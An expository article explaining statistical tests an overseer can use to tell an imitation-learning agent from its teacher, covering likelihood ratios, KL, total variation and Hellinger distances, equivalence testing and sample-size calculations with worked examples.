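# Statistical Tests That Tell an Imitating Agent from Its Teacher

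## Imitators, teachers and the logic of a statistical test

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which engineers train an agent to act like another agent, using examples of that agent's behaviour. It suits tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to specify, such as driving a car or handling objects with a robot arm. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also treats the training of language models as imitation learning, since a model that learns to predict the next word of human writing is learning to do what the writer did. Somebody has to decide whether the trained agent may replace the original, and a natural reason to allow it is that the two behave alike. A statistical test can check whether they do, using a record of actions. A difference too small to notice in any one choice can become clear over a long record.

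### Policies and histories

An agent repeatedly receives an observation and takes an action, and each new observation depends partly on what it did before. The history is the sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The teacher (also called the "demonstrator" or "expert") is the person or system whose policy the agent should copy. The imitator is the trained agent, and the overseer is whoever must decide whether the imitator may act in the teacher's place.

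A simulated car can go back to the starting line after every crash, which makes each complete run an episode, independent of the others as long as the policy stays fixed. Many real settings do not restart, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives an example in which the teacher looks after three fussy clients of an expensive travel agency. Whenever a client wants dinner, she sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no answers, one of which is whether the place should have a Michelin star. The clients like variety, so she says yes to each item by feel, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. A client leaves the agency if the recommendations begin to look as if they came from somebody else's preferences.

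Suppose an imitator takes over and gets every probability right except one. For a client who always wants a Michelin star, it asks for the star only 99 times in 100. This is a very close copy if each choice is scored separately. But the client leaves after the first dinner without a star, and the chance of getting through a hundred dinners without a miss is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. By then the imitator has probably lost a client whom the teacher would almost certainly have kept. The requests then stop, and the imitator is in a situation that the teacher's records hardly cover. Cohen and colleagues therefore distinguish the usual objective of imitation, producing actions like the teacher's, from its purpose, which is for events to unfold as they would have with the teacher in charge.

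An imitator can also match its teacher's overall frequencies while producing different histories. If the teacher sends a client to a vegetarian restaurant every other evening and the imitator decides by tossing a coin each evening, both choose the restaurant half of the time, but two vegetarian evenings in a row can only come from the imitator. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that, for a broad family of measures of difference, two policies differ at least as much in their whole histories as in their average mix of situations and actions.

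### How imitators are made

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents three foundational methods. Behavioural cloning uses a record of the situations the teacher met and what it did in each to fit a policy that predicts the action from the situation. The record covers only situations the teacher reached, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that a single mistake can take the learner outside them, where it makes more mistakes. Their method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the imitator act, asks the teacher what it would have done in the situations that came up, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced the third method, in which a classifier learns to tell the imitator's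 behaviour from the teacher's while the imitator learns to fool it. This training already includes a kind of test, but the classifier evaluates single pairs of situation and action rather than whole histories. With a limited amount of teaching, all three methods usually leave some difference between the imitator and the teacher.

### Two hypotheses, two kinds of error

In a simple example, a teacher and an imitator each choose between two actions, A and B, in ordinary situations. The teacher picks A with probability 0.50 and the imitator picks it with probability 0.55, regardless of what came before. An overseer has a record of choices made by one of them and wants to know which.

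A hypothesis test is a rule for when to reject a given hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. The overseer fixes the rule before looking at the record. Here the null hypothesis is that the teacher was acting, and the alternative is that the imitator was. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when the teacher produced the record, and its probability is the false alarm rate. A type II error is failing to reject it when the imitator produced the record, and its probability is the miss rate.

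Lowering one error rate on the same evidence generally raises the other, so somebody has to choose a balance. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this to the old question of whether it is worse for a court to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. They thought the answer depended on the consequences and left it to the investigator. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of screening for a lethal illness, where a false alarm does far less harm than a miss.

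Both rates describe the rule, not any single verdict. Neyman and Pearson thought a test could supply a rule of behaviour that would keep us from being wrong too often in the long run, but could not show whether one particular hypothesis was true.

To decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, the overseer needs to know whether the record is more probable under the alternative, and by how much. A low probability under the null hypothesis is not enough, because every long record is improbable. When the teacher is acting, any particular sequence of twenty choices has a probability of less than one in a million, even if it looks ordinary.

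### The likelihood ratio

We can answer this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed actions under the imitator's policy divided by their probability under the teacher's. Each A multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each B multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A record of six As and four Bs therefore has a ratio of about 1.16, which is very weak evidence for the imitator. We usually take the logarithm of the ratio, which turns the product into a sum.

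The full probability of a history also includes the probability of every observation. These factors are the same in the numerator and denominator, and so cancel, if the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever took it. Cohen and colleagues call this condition fairness. When it holds, an overseer who knows both policies can compute the ratio without a model of the environment.

The likelihood ratio test flags a record when the ratio exceeds a threshold. Neyman and Pearson proved that, when both hypotheses specify every probability, no other rule with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

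A record of two choices shows why it holds. The possible records are AA, AB, BA and BB, and the teacher produces each with probability 0.25. An overseer who accepts a false alarm rate of 0.25 can flag one of them. The imitator produces AA with probability 0.3025, AB and BA with probability 0.2475 each, and BB with probability 0.2025. The overseer should flag AA because the imitator produces it most often, and AA also has the highest likelihood ratio, 1.21.

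The general proof is similar. It compares the set of records that the likelihood ratio test flags with any other set that has the same total probability under the teacher.

1. Records that belong to both sets make no difference to the comparison, so set them aside. The two remainders still have equal probability under the teacher.
2. Every record left in the first set has a ratio at or above the threshold. Every record left in the rival set has a ratio at or below it.
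3. The imitator therefore produces the first remainder at least as often as it produces the rival one, and the rival rule cannot catch it more often.

When there are few possible records, the overseer may have to randomise at the threshold to hit a chosen false alarm rate, as Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) note in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*. If an overseer sees a single choice and allows a false alarm rate of 0.05, the best rule is to ignore every B and flag an A one time in ten. This catches the imitator with probability 0.055, compared with 0.05 for flagging at random without looking at the choice, so a single choice gives almost no evidence of who made it.

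The lemma also shows what to measure. With these two policies, the ratio depends only on how many As and Bs the record contains, so counting As is the best possible test. An overseer who instead counted how often the agent switched between actions would compare a rate of 0.500 with one of 0.495 and lose nearly all of the evidence. The loss from a poor choice of measure is often milder. Neyman and Pearson worked out a case with samples of five from a normal population with a known mean, where the standard deviation was twice as large under the alternative hypothesis as under the null. At a false alarm rate of 0.01, the best criterion had a miss rate of 0.42, while the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, had a miss rate of 0.49.

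This assumes that the overseer knows both policies in full. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it fixes every probability and composite if it leaves any unspecified. "The agent picks A with probability 0.55" is simple, while "The agent differs from the teacher" is composite. No single rule is best against every policy a composite hypothesis covers. Here, an unusually large number of As suggests an imitator at 0.55, and an unusually small number suggests one at 0.45. The teacher's policy may also be uncertain, since the travel agent in the example could not have written down the probabilities she was using.

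### Three distances between policies

A test works better the further apart the two policies are, and there are several ways of measuring how far that is.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected log likelihood ratio when the first of two distributions is the true one. For one choice, from imitator to teacher, it is

0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is how far a single choice raises the log ratio, on average, when the imitator is acting. An individual choice moves it much further, up by 0.095 for an A or down by 0.105 for a B, so in a short record chance swamps the drift. Over a long record the ups and downs partly cancel and the drift keeps accumulating.

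Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For one choice it is

|0.55 − 0.50| = 0.05.

The smallest sum of false alarm rate and miss rate that the overseer can achieve is one minus the total variation distance. For instance, flagging every A gives a false alarm rate of 0.50 and a miss rate of 0.45, which add up to 0.95, compared with 1 for guessing.

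Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. To find its square, multiply the two probabilities of each action, take the square root, add up the results and subtract the total from one:

1 − √(0.55 × 0.50) − √(0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.00125.

The distance itself is about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, under the definition Canonne and colleagues use. Foster and colleagues leave out a factor of one half, so their squared distances are twice as large. The squared distance is useful mainly because the number of independent samples needed to tell two distributions apart is roughly proportional to its inverse.

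The measures differ sharply when the imitator sometimes does what the teacher never does. In the earlier example, the client always wants a Michelin star, and the imitator asks for one 99 times in 100. For a single dinner, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.005. The KL divergence from imitator to teacher is infinite, because one request without a star proves that the request did not come from the teacher. The KL divergence from teacher to imitator is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.010, because the teacher never does anything that the imitator would not do.

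The direction of the divergence also matters in training. Ke and colleagues describe a driver who steers around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and an imitator whose policy is too simple to represent both options separately. If training minimises the divergence from teacher to imitator, the imitator spreads its choices over both sides and often drives into the obstacle between them. If training minimises the divergence from imitator to teacher, the imitator always picks the same side. It avoids the obstacle but is still easy to tell from the teacher, because a teacher who picks sides with equal probability would pass ten obstacles in a row on the left only about once in a thousand attempts.

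## Stating the equivalence claim so that a test can refute it

The driver who always passes obstacles on the left is as safe as a teacher who varies the side, but the two are easy to tell apart. Whether this driver "behaves like the teacher" depends on what the overseer means by the phrase, which can stand for at least four claims of different strength. A record that refutes one of these claims may be consistent with another.

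### Four claims of different strength

From strongest to weakest, the claims are:

1. Actions: after every possible history, the imitator gives each action the same probability as the teacher does.
2. Histories: in a given environment, the imitator produces each history with the same probability as the teacher does.
3. Events: certain named events, such as a collision, are as probable with the imitator in charge as with the teacher.
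4. Scores: the two have the same average score or success rate.

Suppose an imitator may take over from a human operator who steers a delivery robot around one floor of a hospital. The imitator chooses exactly as the operator does in every situation that can arise on that floor, but it would drive into an open lift shaft if it ever met one. Because the floor has no lift, the claim about histories is true even though the claim about actions is false, and no record from that floor can reveal the difference, however long it is. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which two models of an environment differ but data gathered under one fixed policy cannot separate them at any sample size.

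A match in histories is in turn stronger than a match in events. For example, the operator might always take the east corridor while a different imitator always takes the west one. Under both policies, the robot delivers on time in 90% of runs, arrives late in 8% and hits somebody in 2%. The event probabilities match, but an observer can tell the two policies apart at the first turn.

A third imitator also delivers on time in 90% of runs, the same rate as the operator, but all of its failures are collisions, so it hits somebody five times as often. With a graded score, two policies can have the same average even if they complete the task at different rates. For example, a policy that always finishes half of a task has the same average as one that finishes the whole task half of the time and otherwise does nothing.

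Success rates and action frequencies depend only on the distribution of histories, as *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) notes, so two policies with the same distribution match on all such statistics. A score here is any rule that gives each history a number from 0 to 1. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that the largest difference in average score between two policies, over all scores, equals the total variation distance between their distributions of histories. The score that attains this maximum gives 1 to every history that the imitator produces more often than the teacher, and 0 to the rest. Two policies therefore agree on every score exactly when their distributions of histories are the same, but agreement on one score is very weak evidence that the distributions match. In the corridor example, a score that gives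 1 for turning west separates the policies completely.

Two language models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Engineers store models at lower precision to make them cheaper to run, and often present these compressed models as equivalent to the originals. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons from public test results. The compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones on a set of 198 questions. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a set this small, but the pattern across the 145 comparisons is hard to dismiss.

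A weaker equivalence claim is sometimes the better one to make. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave robots a video of a person doing a task and had them do it in scenes of their own. If the scene is identical, a robot can copy the motion. If someone has moved the objects, it can only bring them to the same final state, and if the objects are different ones of the same kind, it can only do the same task. If the person filled a cup from a teapot and the robot has only a tap, it can only serve the same purpose. Using the tap would count as a failure if the claim were about action probabilities. The nine models in the study performed about equally well at the first three levels and far worse at the last.

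An overseer who mainly fears accidents may also want a one-sided claim that any event that is extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an imitator that asks the teacher for help when it is unsure, provided that the teacher's true policy remains among the models that the imitator considers plausible. The imitator may still fail to do some things that the teacher does. The guarantee is also loose, because the upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability under the teacher.

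### What performance tests decide

Roboticists have good statistical tests for comparing policies, but the ones below concern only performance.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence suffices. Each trial ends in success or failure. The null hypothesis is that a new policy succeeds no more often than a baseline, and the alternative is that it succeeds more often. The evaluator fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials, then runs both policies once per round. After each round, the evaluator stops if the two success counts fall in a stopping region computed beforehand. An optimiser makes this region as large as it can at each round while keeping the probability of a false declaration within a set limit, whatever success rate the two policies might share.

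STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential tests. In one experiment, a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of trials and a longer-trained version of it in 92%. STEP detected the improvement after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum set in advance. Smaller gaps take many more trials to confirm. Another policy put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials, and in 59 of 100 when distracting objects were present more often, but STEP reached no decision about the difference. Snyder and colleagues calculated that, if those were the true rates, the evaluator would have to allow about 500 trials in each condition.

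Success or failure is a coarse measure, since a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both count as failures. N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, proposed as a more general test, compares average scores on any scale from 0 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the new policy's average is no higher than the baseline's. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator multiplies it by

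1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the baseline's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses before seeing them. Under the null hypothesis the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the product seldom becomes large. With an error rate of 0.05, the evaluator declares the new policy better when the product reaches 1/0.05 = 20. On five simulated tasks with a total budget of 2,000 trials, N-SCORE used 598 trials with partial credit, while STEP used 1,280 with success or failure alone.

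*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a policy's value is above or below a fixed threshold. The value is the total reward the policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The tester knows the policy and the rewards but not how the environment responds, and learns this by choosing a state and an action and observing the next state. The test gives the wrong answer with probability at most δ. As δ approaches zero, it needs as few samples as any test that divides its sampling among states and actions in the same way. In trials with two, three and five states, a simplified version needed fewer samples than a method adapted from earlier work.

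None of these tests can show that the imitator and the teacher are the same. STEP can show that the new policy is better or, in its two-sided form, that it is worse. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and Snyder and colleagues warn against reading such a result as support for the null hypothesis. Ariu and colleagues assume that the value never equals the threshold, so if an overseer sets the threshold at the teacher's value, the method excludes only the case where the imitator performs exactly as well as the teacher. The tests are still useful to an overseer who needs only adequate performance and can set the threshold a little below the teacher's value, but passing would not show that the imitator takes the same corridor as the teacher.

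### What to settle before the test

The overseer has to settle the details of the equivalence claim before seeing the record. Otherwise, the overseer can usually find a version of the claim that the record supports.

The claim should name the environment, including how often each kind of situation comes up. The delivery imitator matches the operator on a floor without lifts, so the claim should name that floor. The overseer can also limit the claim to a list of test situations. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines equivalence relative to a chosen set of probes and within a tolerance, so two policies can be equivalent for one set of probes but not for another.

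Whether the equivalence claim is true can depend on its horizon, the length of history it covers. The travel-agency imitator that forgets the Michelin star once in a hundred dinners loses the client with probability 0.10 within ten dinners and 0.63 within a hundred. The teacher's probability of losing the client is close to zero. If the overseer accepts a probability up to 0.15 higher than the teacher's, the claim is true for ten dinners and false for a hundred.

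The overseer should also establish what access the tester has to the teacher. If the teacher is a computer program, the tester may be able to read its probability for each action after any history. A human teacher usually cannot state these probabilities but can act again, which gives the tester fresh samples, possibly in situations the tester chooses. Sometimes only old logs exist, and the tester cannot find out what the teacher would have done in situations the logs do not cover.

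Singh's comparisons used only old logs. That worked because both models had usually answered the same questions, and no answer affected which question came next. For some published pairs, the models had answered different questions, so Singh could not compare them item by item. This problem arises routinely when an agent's actions change what it sees next.

### Tolerance and the burden of proof

If the null hypothesis is exact equality and the overseer accepts the imitator whenever the test fails to reject it, the result depends largely on how many choices the overseer recorded. In the running example, the teacher picks A with probability 0.50, and the overseer tests whether the imitator does too, at a false alarm rate of 0.05. With 100 recorded choices, an imitator that picks A with probability 0.55 passes more than 80% of the time. With ten million, an imitator at 0.501 almost always fails.

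Nobody expects an imitator trained on limited data to match its teacher exactly, so rejecting exact equality only confirms that the record was long enough to detect a difference. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does not use a null hypothesis of exact equality for the same reason. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would have been detectable.

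An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the imitator matches its teacher. The overseer chooses a tolerance, which is the largest difference that would not matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large. The imitator passes only if the evidence rules this out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the method to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it to nearly the same extent as the original. An equivalence test directly limits the miss rate for imitators that differ from the teacher by the tolerance or more, whereas a test of exact equality directly limits the false alarm rate.

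The standard procedure is two one-sided tests. To apply it to the running example, we set the tolerance at 0.02 and assume that the overseer knows the teacher's probability is 0.50 and that the imitator's choices are independent.

1. The null hypothesis is that the imitator picks A with probability 0.48 or less, or with probability 0.52 or more.
2. The overseer decides to record 10,000 choices and to accept an imitator outside the tolerance at most 5% of the time.
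3. Suppose that the imitator picks A 5,110 times, a share of 0.511. The standard error, which measures how far such a share typically strays by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5/10,000) = 0.005.
4. The share is 1.8 standard errors below 0.52 and 6.2 above 0.48. Each one-sided test requires at least 1.645, so both reject and the imitator passes.

An equivalent method is to check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.48 and 0.52. Here the interval is 0.511 ± 1.645 × 0.005, or 0.503 to 0.519, so the imitator passes. The interval also excludes 0.50, and a test of exact equality at the usual 0.05 level would have rejected this imitator. Both results are correct, because the imitator differs from the teacher by less than the overseer cares about. The original imitator, at 0.55, would almost certainly fail.

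Suppose instead that the overseer has only a sample of the teacher's behaviour, also of 10,000 choices, exactly half of which were A. The estimated difference is still 0.011, but the standard error rises to 0.0071 because both shares are now uncertain. The 90% interval for the difference extends to 0.0226, so the same imitator fails the test.

A record of fewer than about 1,700 choices cannot pass, because the interval is wider than the whole range from 0.48 to 0.52, even when the overseer knows the teacher's probability. A perfect imitator needs about 5,350 choices to pass 80% of the time. Knopov and Shvai found the same problem in a published comparison of two ways of training a classifier. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other and the tolerance was 0.01, but the experimenters had trained only two models with each method. That design had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence.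 An 80% chance would have required twelve models per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

The formula for choosing a sample size must allow for failure on both sides, because the test has to show that the imitator is neither worse nor better than its teacher by more than the chosen margin. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model were compared, and on 17.66% of the test questions one was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that 2,730 questions would give an 80% chance of establishing equal accuracy within two percentage points. That formula allows for failure on only one side, so the actual chance is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,780 questions.

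The worked test is also limited because it only concerns how often the imitator picks A, which is a claim about a single event. An imitator that strictly alternated between A and B would pass easily. To test a claim about histories, the overseer has to compare whole histories, or at least sequences of choices. When choices depend on what came before, the independent units are episodes rather than choices, and ten long episodes may contain much less information than 10,000 independent decisions. Knopov and Shvai count training runs for a similar reason, since testing each model on more items does not reduce the variation between trained models.

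The tolerance has to be based on the consequences of a difference, which statistics alone cannot determine. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows a difference of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree with one another by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its tolerance at 5 percentage points in advance and also reports results at 3 and 7, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice. But when Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none had stated a numerical tolerance beforehand.

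Another option is to report the smallest tolerance that the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. For the record with 5,110 As, that tolerance is 0.0192. This gives readers more information than a bare pass, but somebody still has to judge whether 0.0192 is small enough, and it is easier to be strict before seeing the number.

The claim should also specify what the tolerance applies to. A difference of 0.02 in each choice can grow into a far larger difference between whole histories. A tolerance can also greatly increase the data a test needs when there are very many possible situations.

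### Marks that reveal who acted

A record may contain signs of who was acting that are unrelated to how well the imitator chooses. For example, the imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed sometimes asks the teacher to choose. It keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the teacher with the remaining probability.

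Suppose the teacher's probability of choosing A is 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55 under the plausible models, and the true value is 0.50. The imitator picks A or B itself with probability 0.45 each, and asks the teacher for help with probability 0.10. When asked, the teacher picks A half of the time. The overall probability of A is then 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.50, the same as the teacher's. But if the log records who made each choice, nine entries in ten will, on average, show that the imitator chose, and one such entry is enough to tell it from the teacher.

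For this reason, Cohen and colleagues leave out the record of requests when they bound the KL divergence between imitator and teacher, and compare only actions and observations. The clients in their travel-agency simulation also see only actions and observations. Each client in effect runs a likelihood ratio test and leaves once some other set of preferences explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. An overseer who could see the request log could have identified the imitator almost immediately.

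Human judges need similar protection. Zhou and colleagues showed judges pairs of robot recordings in random order and without the models' names, so that their opinions of particular models could not affect the scores.

Deleting a mark from the log is enough only if nothing in the environment responded to it. If clients have to wait while the imitator consults the teacher, some may leave, and the histories will then differ even after the overseer removes every request from the log. The environment fails the fairness condition because it treats the same recommendation differently depending on who made it. The overseer should then make the requests part of the claim, for instance by requiring that they occur in fewer than 2% of steps and that no reply takes more than a minute. The claim should also cover any other mark that matters to the people affected. An overseer who strips response times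 from the log, for example, can no longer claim that the imitator is as quick as the teacher.

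## How many decisions are needed to tell two policies apart

After settling the equivalence claim, an overseer must decide how many decisions to record. If the overseer knows both policies in full and fixes the number in advance, the number needed depends on how quickly evidence builds up along a history. A test that may stop early usually needs fewer decisions, and an overseer who knows less about the teacher needs more.

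### Why the environment drops out

As long as the environment treats both agents alike, its probabilities cancel from the likelihood ratio. A short history shows how.

Suppose A means the hospital robot turns left and B means it turns right. As in the running example, the operator picks A with probability 0.50 and the imitator with probability 0.55. The robot turns left, meets a trolley (which happens after 30% of left turns), and then turns right. The imitator produces this history with probability 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.07425, and the operator with probability 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.075. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.99. The trolley's 0.30 cancels, leaving 1.1 × 0.9.

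The same happens in a history of any length. If hₜ is the history just before decision t and aₜ is the action taken, then

likelihood ratio = product over all t of imitator(aₜ | hₜ) / teacher(aₜ | hₜ).

The trolley therefore gives no evidence about who was steering, although it affects which choices come up later. The same cancellation also helps in training. Foster and colleagues observe that fitting a policy to the teacher's actions by maximum likelihood also fits the distribution of whole histories, so the engineer needs no model of the environment.

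The environment's probabilities cancel only if the record includes the actions themselves. If the overseer sees only where the robot ends up, several sequences of turns may have led there, and the overseer needs the environment's probabilities to weigh them. A less detailed record also never makes two policies easier to tell apart. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, note that total variation distance, Hellinger distance and KL divergence can only stay the same or fall when an observer sees less.

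### Adding up the evidence

The log likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per decision, and its expected value when the imitator acts is the KL divergence between the imitator's and the teacher's distributions of histories.

1. Fix a decision and the history before it. The expected log ratio for that decision is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities after that history.
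2. Average this over the histories that the imitator produces up to that point.
3. Add up the averages for all the decisions. This is legitimate even if the decisions depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

The result is the chain rule:

KL between histories = sum over t of the imitator's average of KL(imitator(· | hₜ), teacher(· | hₜ)).

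*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the rule in this form for transcripts in which each step may depend on everything before it. In the running example, each decision contributes 0.0050 nats, so 1,000 decisions contribute about 5 nats in total.

In any single history, the log likelihood ratio is the sum of the divergences at the situations the imitator met, plus noise that averages zero. Huttegger and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequences of two-way choices. How fast the ratio tends to rise therefore depends on which situations the imitator meets.

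The averages in the chain rule are taken over the imitator's own histories. If the imitator matches the operator except when a trolley blocks the way, and this happens in one decision out of twenty, the total grows a twentieth as fast as it would if every decision were like that, so the record must be about twenty times as long. The reverse divergence, from teacher to imitator, averages over the teacher's histories, so situations that only the imitator gets into add nothing to it, however the imitator behaves there.

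Estimating the sum requires letting the imitator act and finding out what the teacher would have done at each step. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a record in which the imitator acts and the teacher supplies an extra action at every step without affecting what happens next. The paper uses this record for training rather than testing, but it contains the information needed to apply the chain rule.

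The rule also covers imitators that match every overall frequency. Suppose a teacher repeats its previous choice with probability 0.55, while the imitator tosses a fair coin each time. Both pick A half of the time, so counting As is almost useless. But after any history, the teacher's probabilities for the next action are 0.55 and 0.45, while the imitator's are 0.50 each. These are the probabilities from the running example with the roles exchanged, so an overseer who counts repetitions can tell the policies apart about as quickly as in that example.

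### Limits on any test of fixed length

A test of fixed length amounts to a set of histories that the overseer will flag. The false alarm rate is the set's probability under the teacher, and the miss rate is one minus its probability under the imitator. Their sum is therefore one minus the difference between these two probabilities. Since no set has a difference larger than the total variation distance,

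false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance between histories.

Statisticians call this Le Cam's bound, and the likelihood ratio test with a threshold of 1 attains it. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin (2017), in *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory*, describe the same fact as a guessing game. A fair coin flip determines which of two distributions a sample is drawn from, and the best guesser is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions.

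The bound is exact but awkward to use, because total variation distance does not add up from one decision to the next. When the distance is 0.05 per decision, the distance over twenty decisions is 0.18, not 1, so the two error rates still sum to 0.82.

Hellinger distance is easier to work with. The Hellinger affinity is one minus the squared distance, which equals the sum over all histories of the square root of the product of each history's probabilities under the two policies. When decisions are independent, their affinities multiply, so in the running example the affinity is 0.99875 for one decision and 0.99875^n for n. The affinity gives both an upper and a lower bound on the smallest achievable sum of error rates.

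1. The smallest sum of error rates equals the total, over all histories, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The square root of a product is never less than the smaller factor, so the smallest sum is at most the affinity.
2. The larger probabilities add up to two minus the smallest sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared affinity is at most the product of these two totals, and hence at most twice the smallest sum. The smallest sum is therefore at least half of the squared affinity.
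3. The affinity is also the imitator's average of exp(−L/2), where L is the log likelihood ratio. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least exp(−KL/2).

Combining the last two steps gives the Bretagnolle–Huber bound:

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ ½ exp(−KL between histories).

The Bretagnolle-Huber bound is convenient because it uses the KL divergence, which can be computed directly with the chain rule even when decisions depend on one another. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) traces the bound to work by Bretagnolle and Huber in 1978 and 1979, and shows that 0.69 can replace its factor of one half.

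For short records, Pinsker's inequality usually gives a better limit. It caps the total variation distance at the square root of half the KL divergence. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares it with another version of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound and finds that Pinsker's is tighter only when the KL divergence is below about 1.59 nats.

The table applies both limits to the running example and sets them beside the smallest sum of error rates that any test can achieve.

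| Decisions | Total KL (nats) | Sum at least (Pinsker) | Sum at least (Bretagnolle–Huber) | Smallest achievable sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 320 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 5.01 | none | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 10.02 | none | 0.00002 | 0.025 |

### Sample sizes for the running example

Suppose the overseer wants the two error rates to sum to at most 0.1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound then requires ½ exp(−0.0050n) to be at most 0.1, so the total divergence must be at least ln 5, or 1.61 nats. That takes at least about 320 decisions. Replacing the ½ with the sharper factor of 0.69 raises this minimum to about 390.

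These are lower limits, and 320 decisions are not enough. The table shows that the best test at that length is wrong 18% to 19% of the time on average. The affinity gives a narrower range, with at least about 640 decisions needed and about 1,840 certainly enough.

To find the actual number we can use the best test, which here is a simple count of As. Over n decisions the teacher's count averages 0.50n and the imitator's 0.55n, and each typically strays from its average by about half the square root of n. For error rates of 5%, the threshold has to lie 1.645 such deviations above the teacher's average and as many below the imitator's. This requires

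0.05n ≈ 1.645 × (0.500 + 0.497) × √n,

which gives n of about 1,080. At that length, an overseer who flags any record with 568 or more As has a false alarm rate of about 4.7% and a miss rate of about 5.3%.

With 1,000 decisions, the likelihood ratio passes 1 at 526 As. Flagging at that count gives a false alarm rate of 5.3% and a miss rate of 6.0%. The average of the two, about 5.7%, is well above exp(−5), which is less than 1%, even though the total KL divergence is 5 nats. The error rate is higher because the log ratio varies a great deal from record to record. When the imitator is acting, the log ratio has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so it falls below zero fairly often.

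The gap between the two average counts grows in proportion to n, the number of decisions, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n. The ratio of the gap to the variation therefore grows with the square root of n. If the gap per decision is half as large, it takes four times as many decisions to detect with the same certainty. An imitator that picks A with probability 0.60 takes about 265 decisions to detect with 5% errors, one at 0.51 takes about 27,000, and one at 0.501 takes about 2.7 million.

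The KL divergence follows the same pattern. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* derives an exact formula for it when two coins are biased equally in opposite directions. For coins at 0.55 and 0.45, the formula gives 0.0201 nats, which is four times the 0.0050 nats in the running example, where the gap is half as wide.

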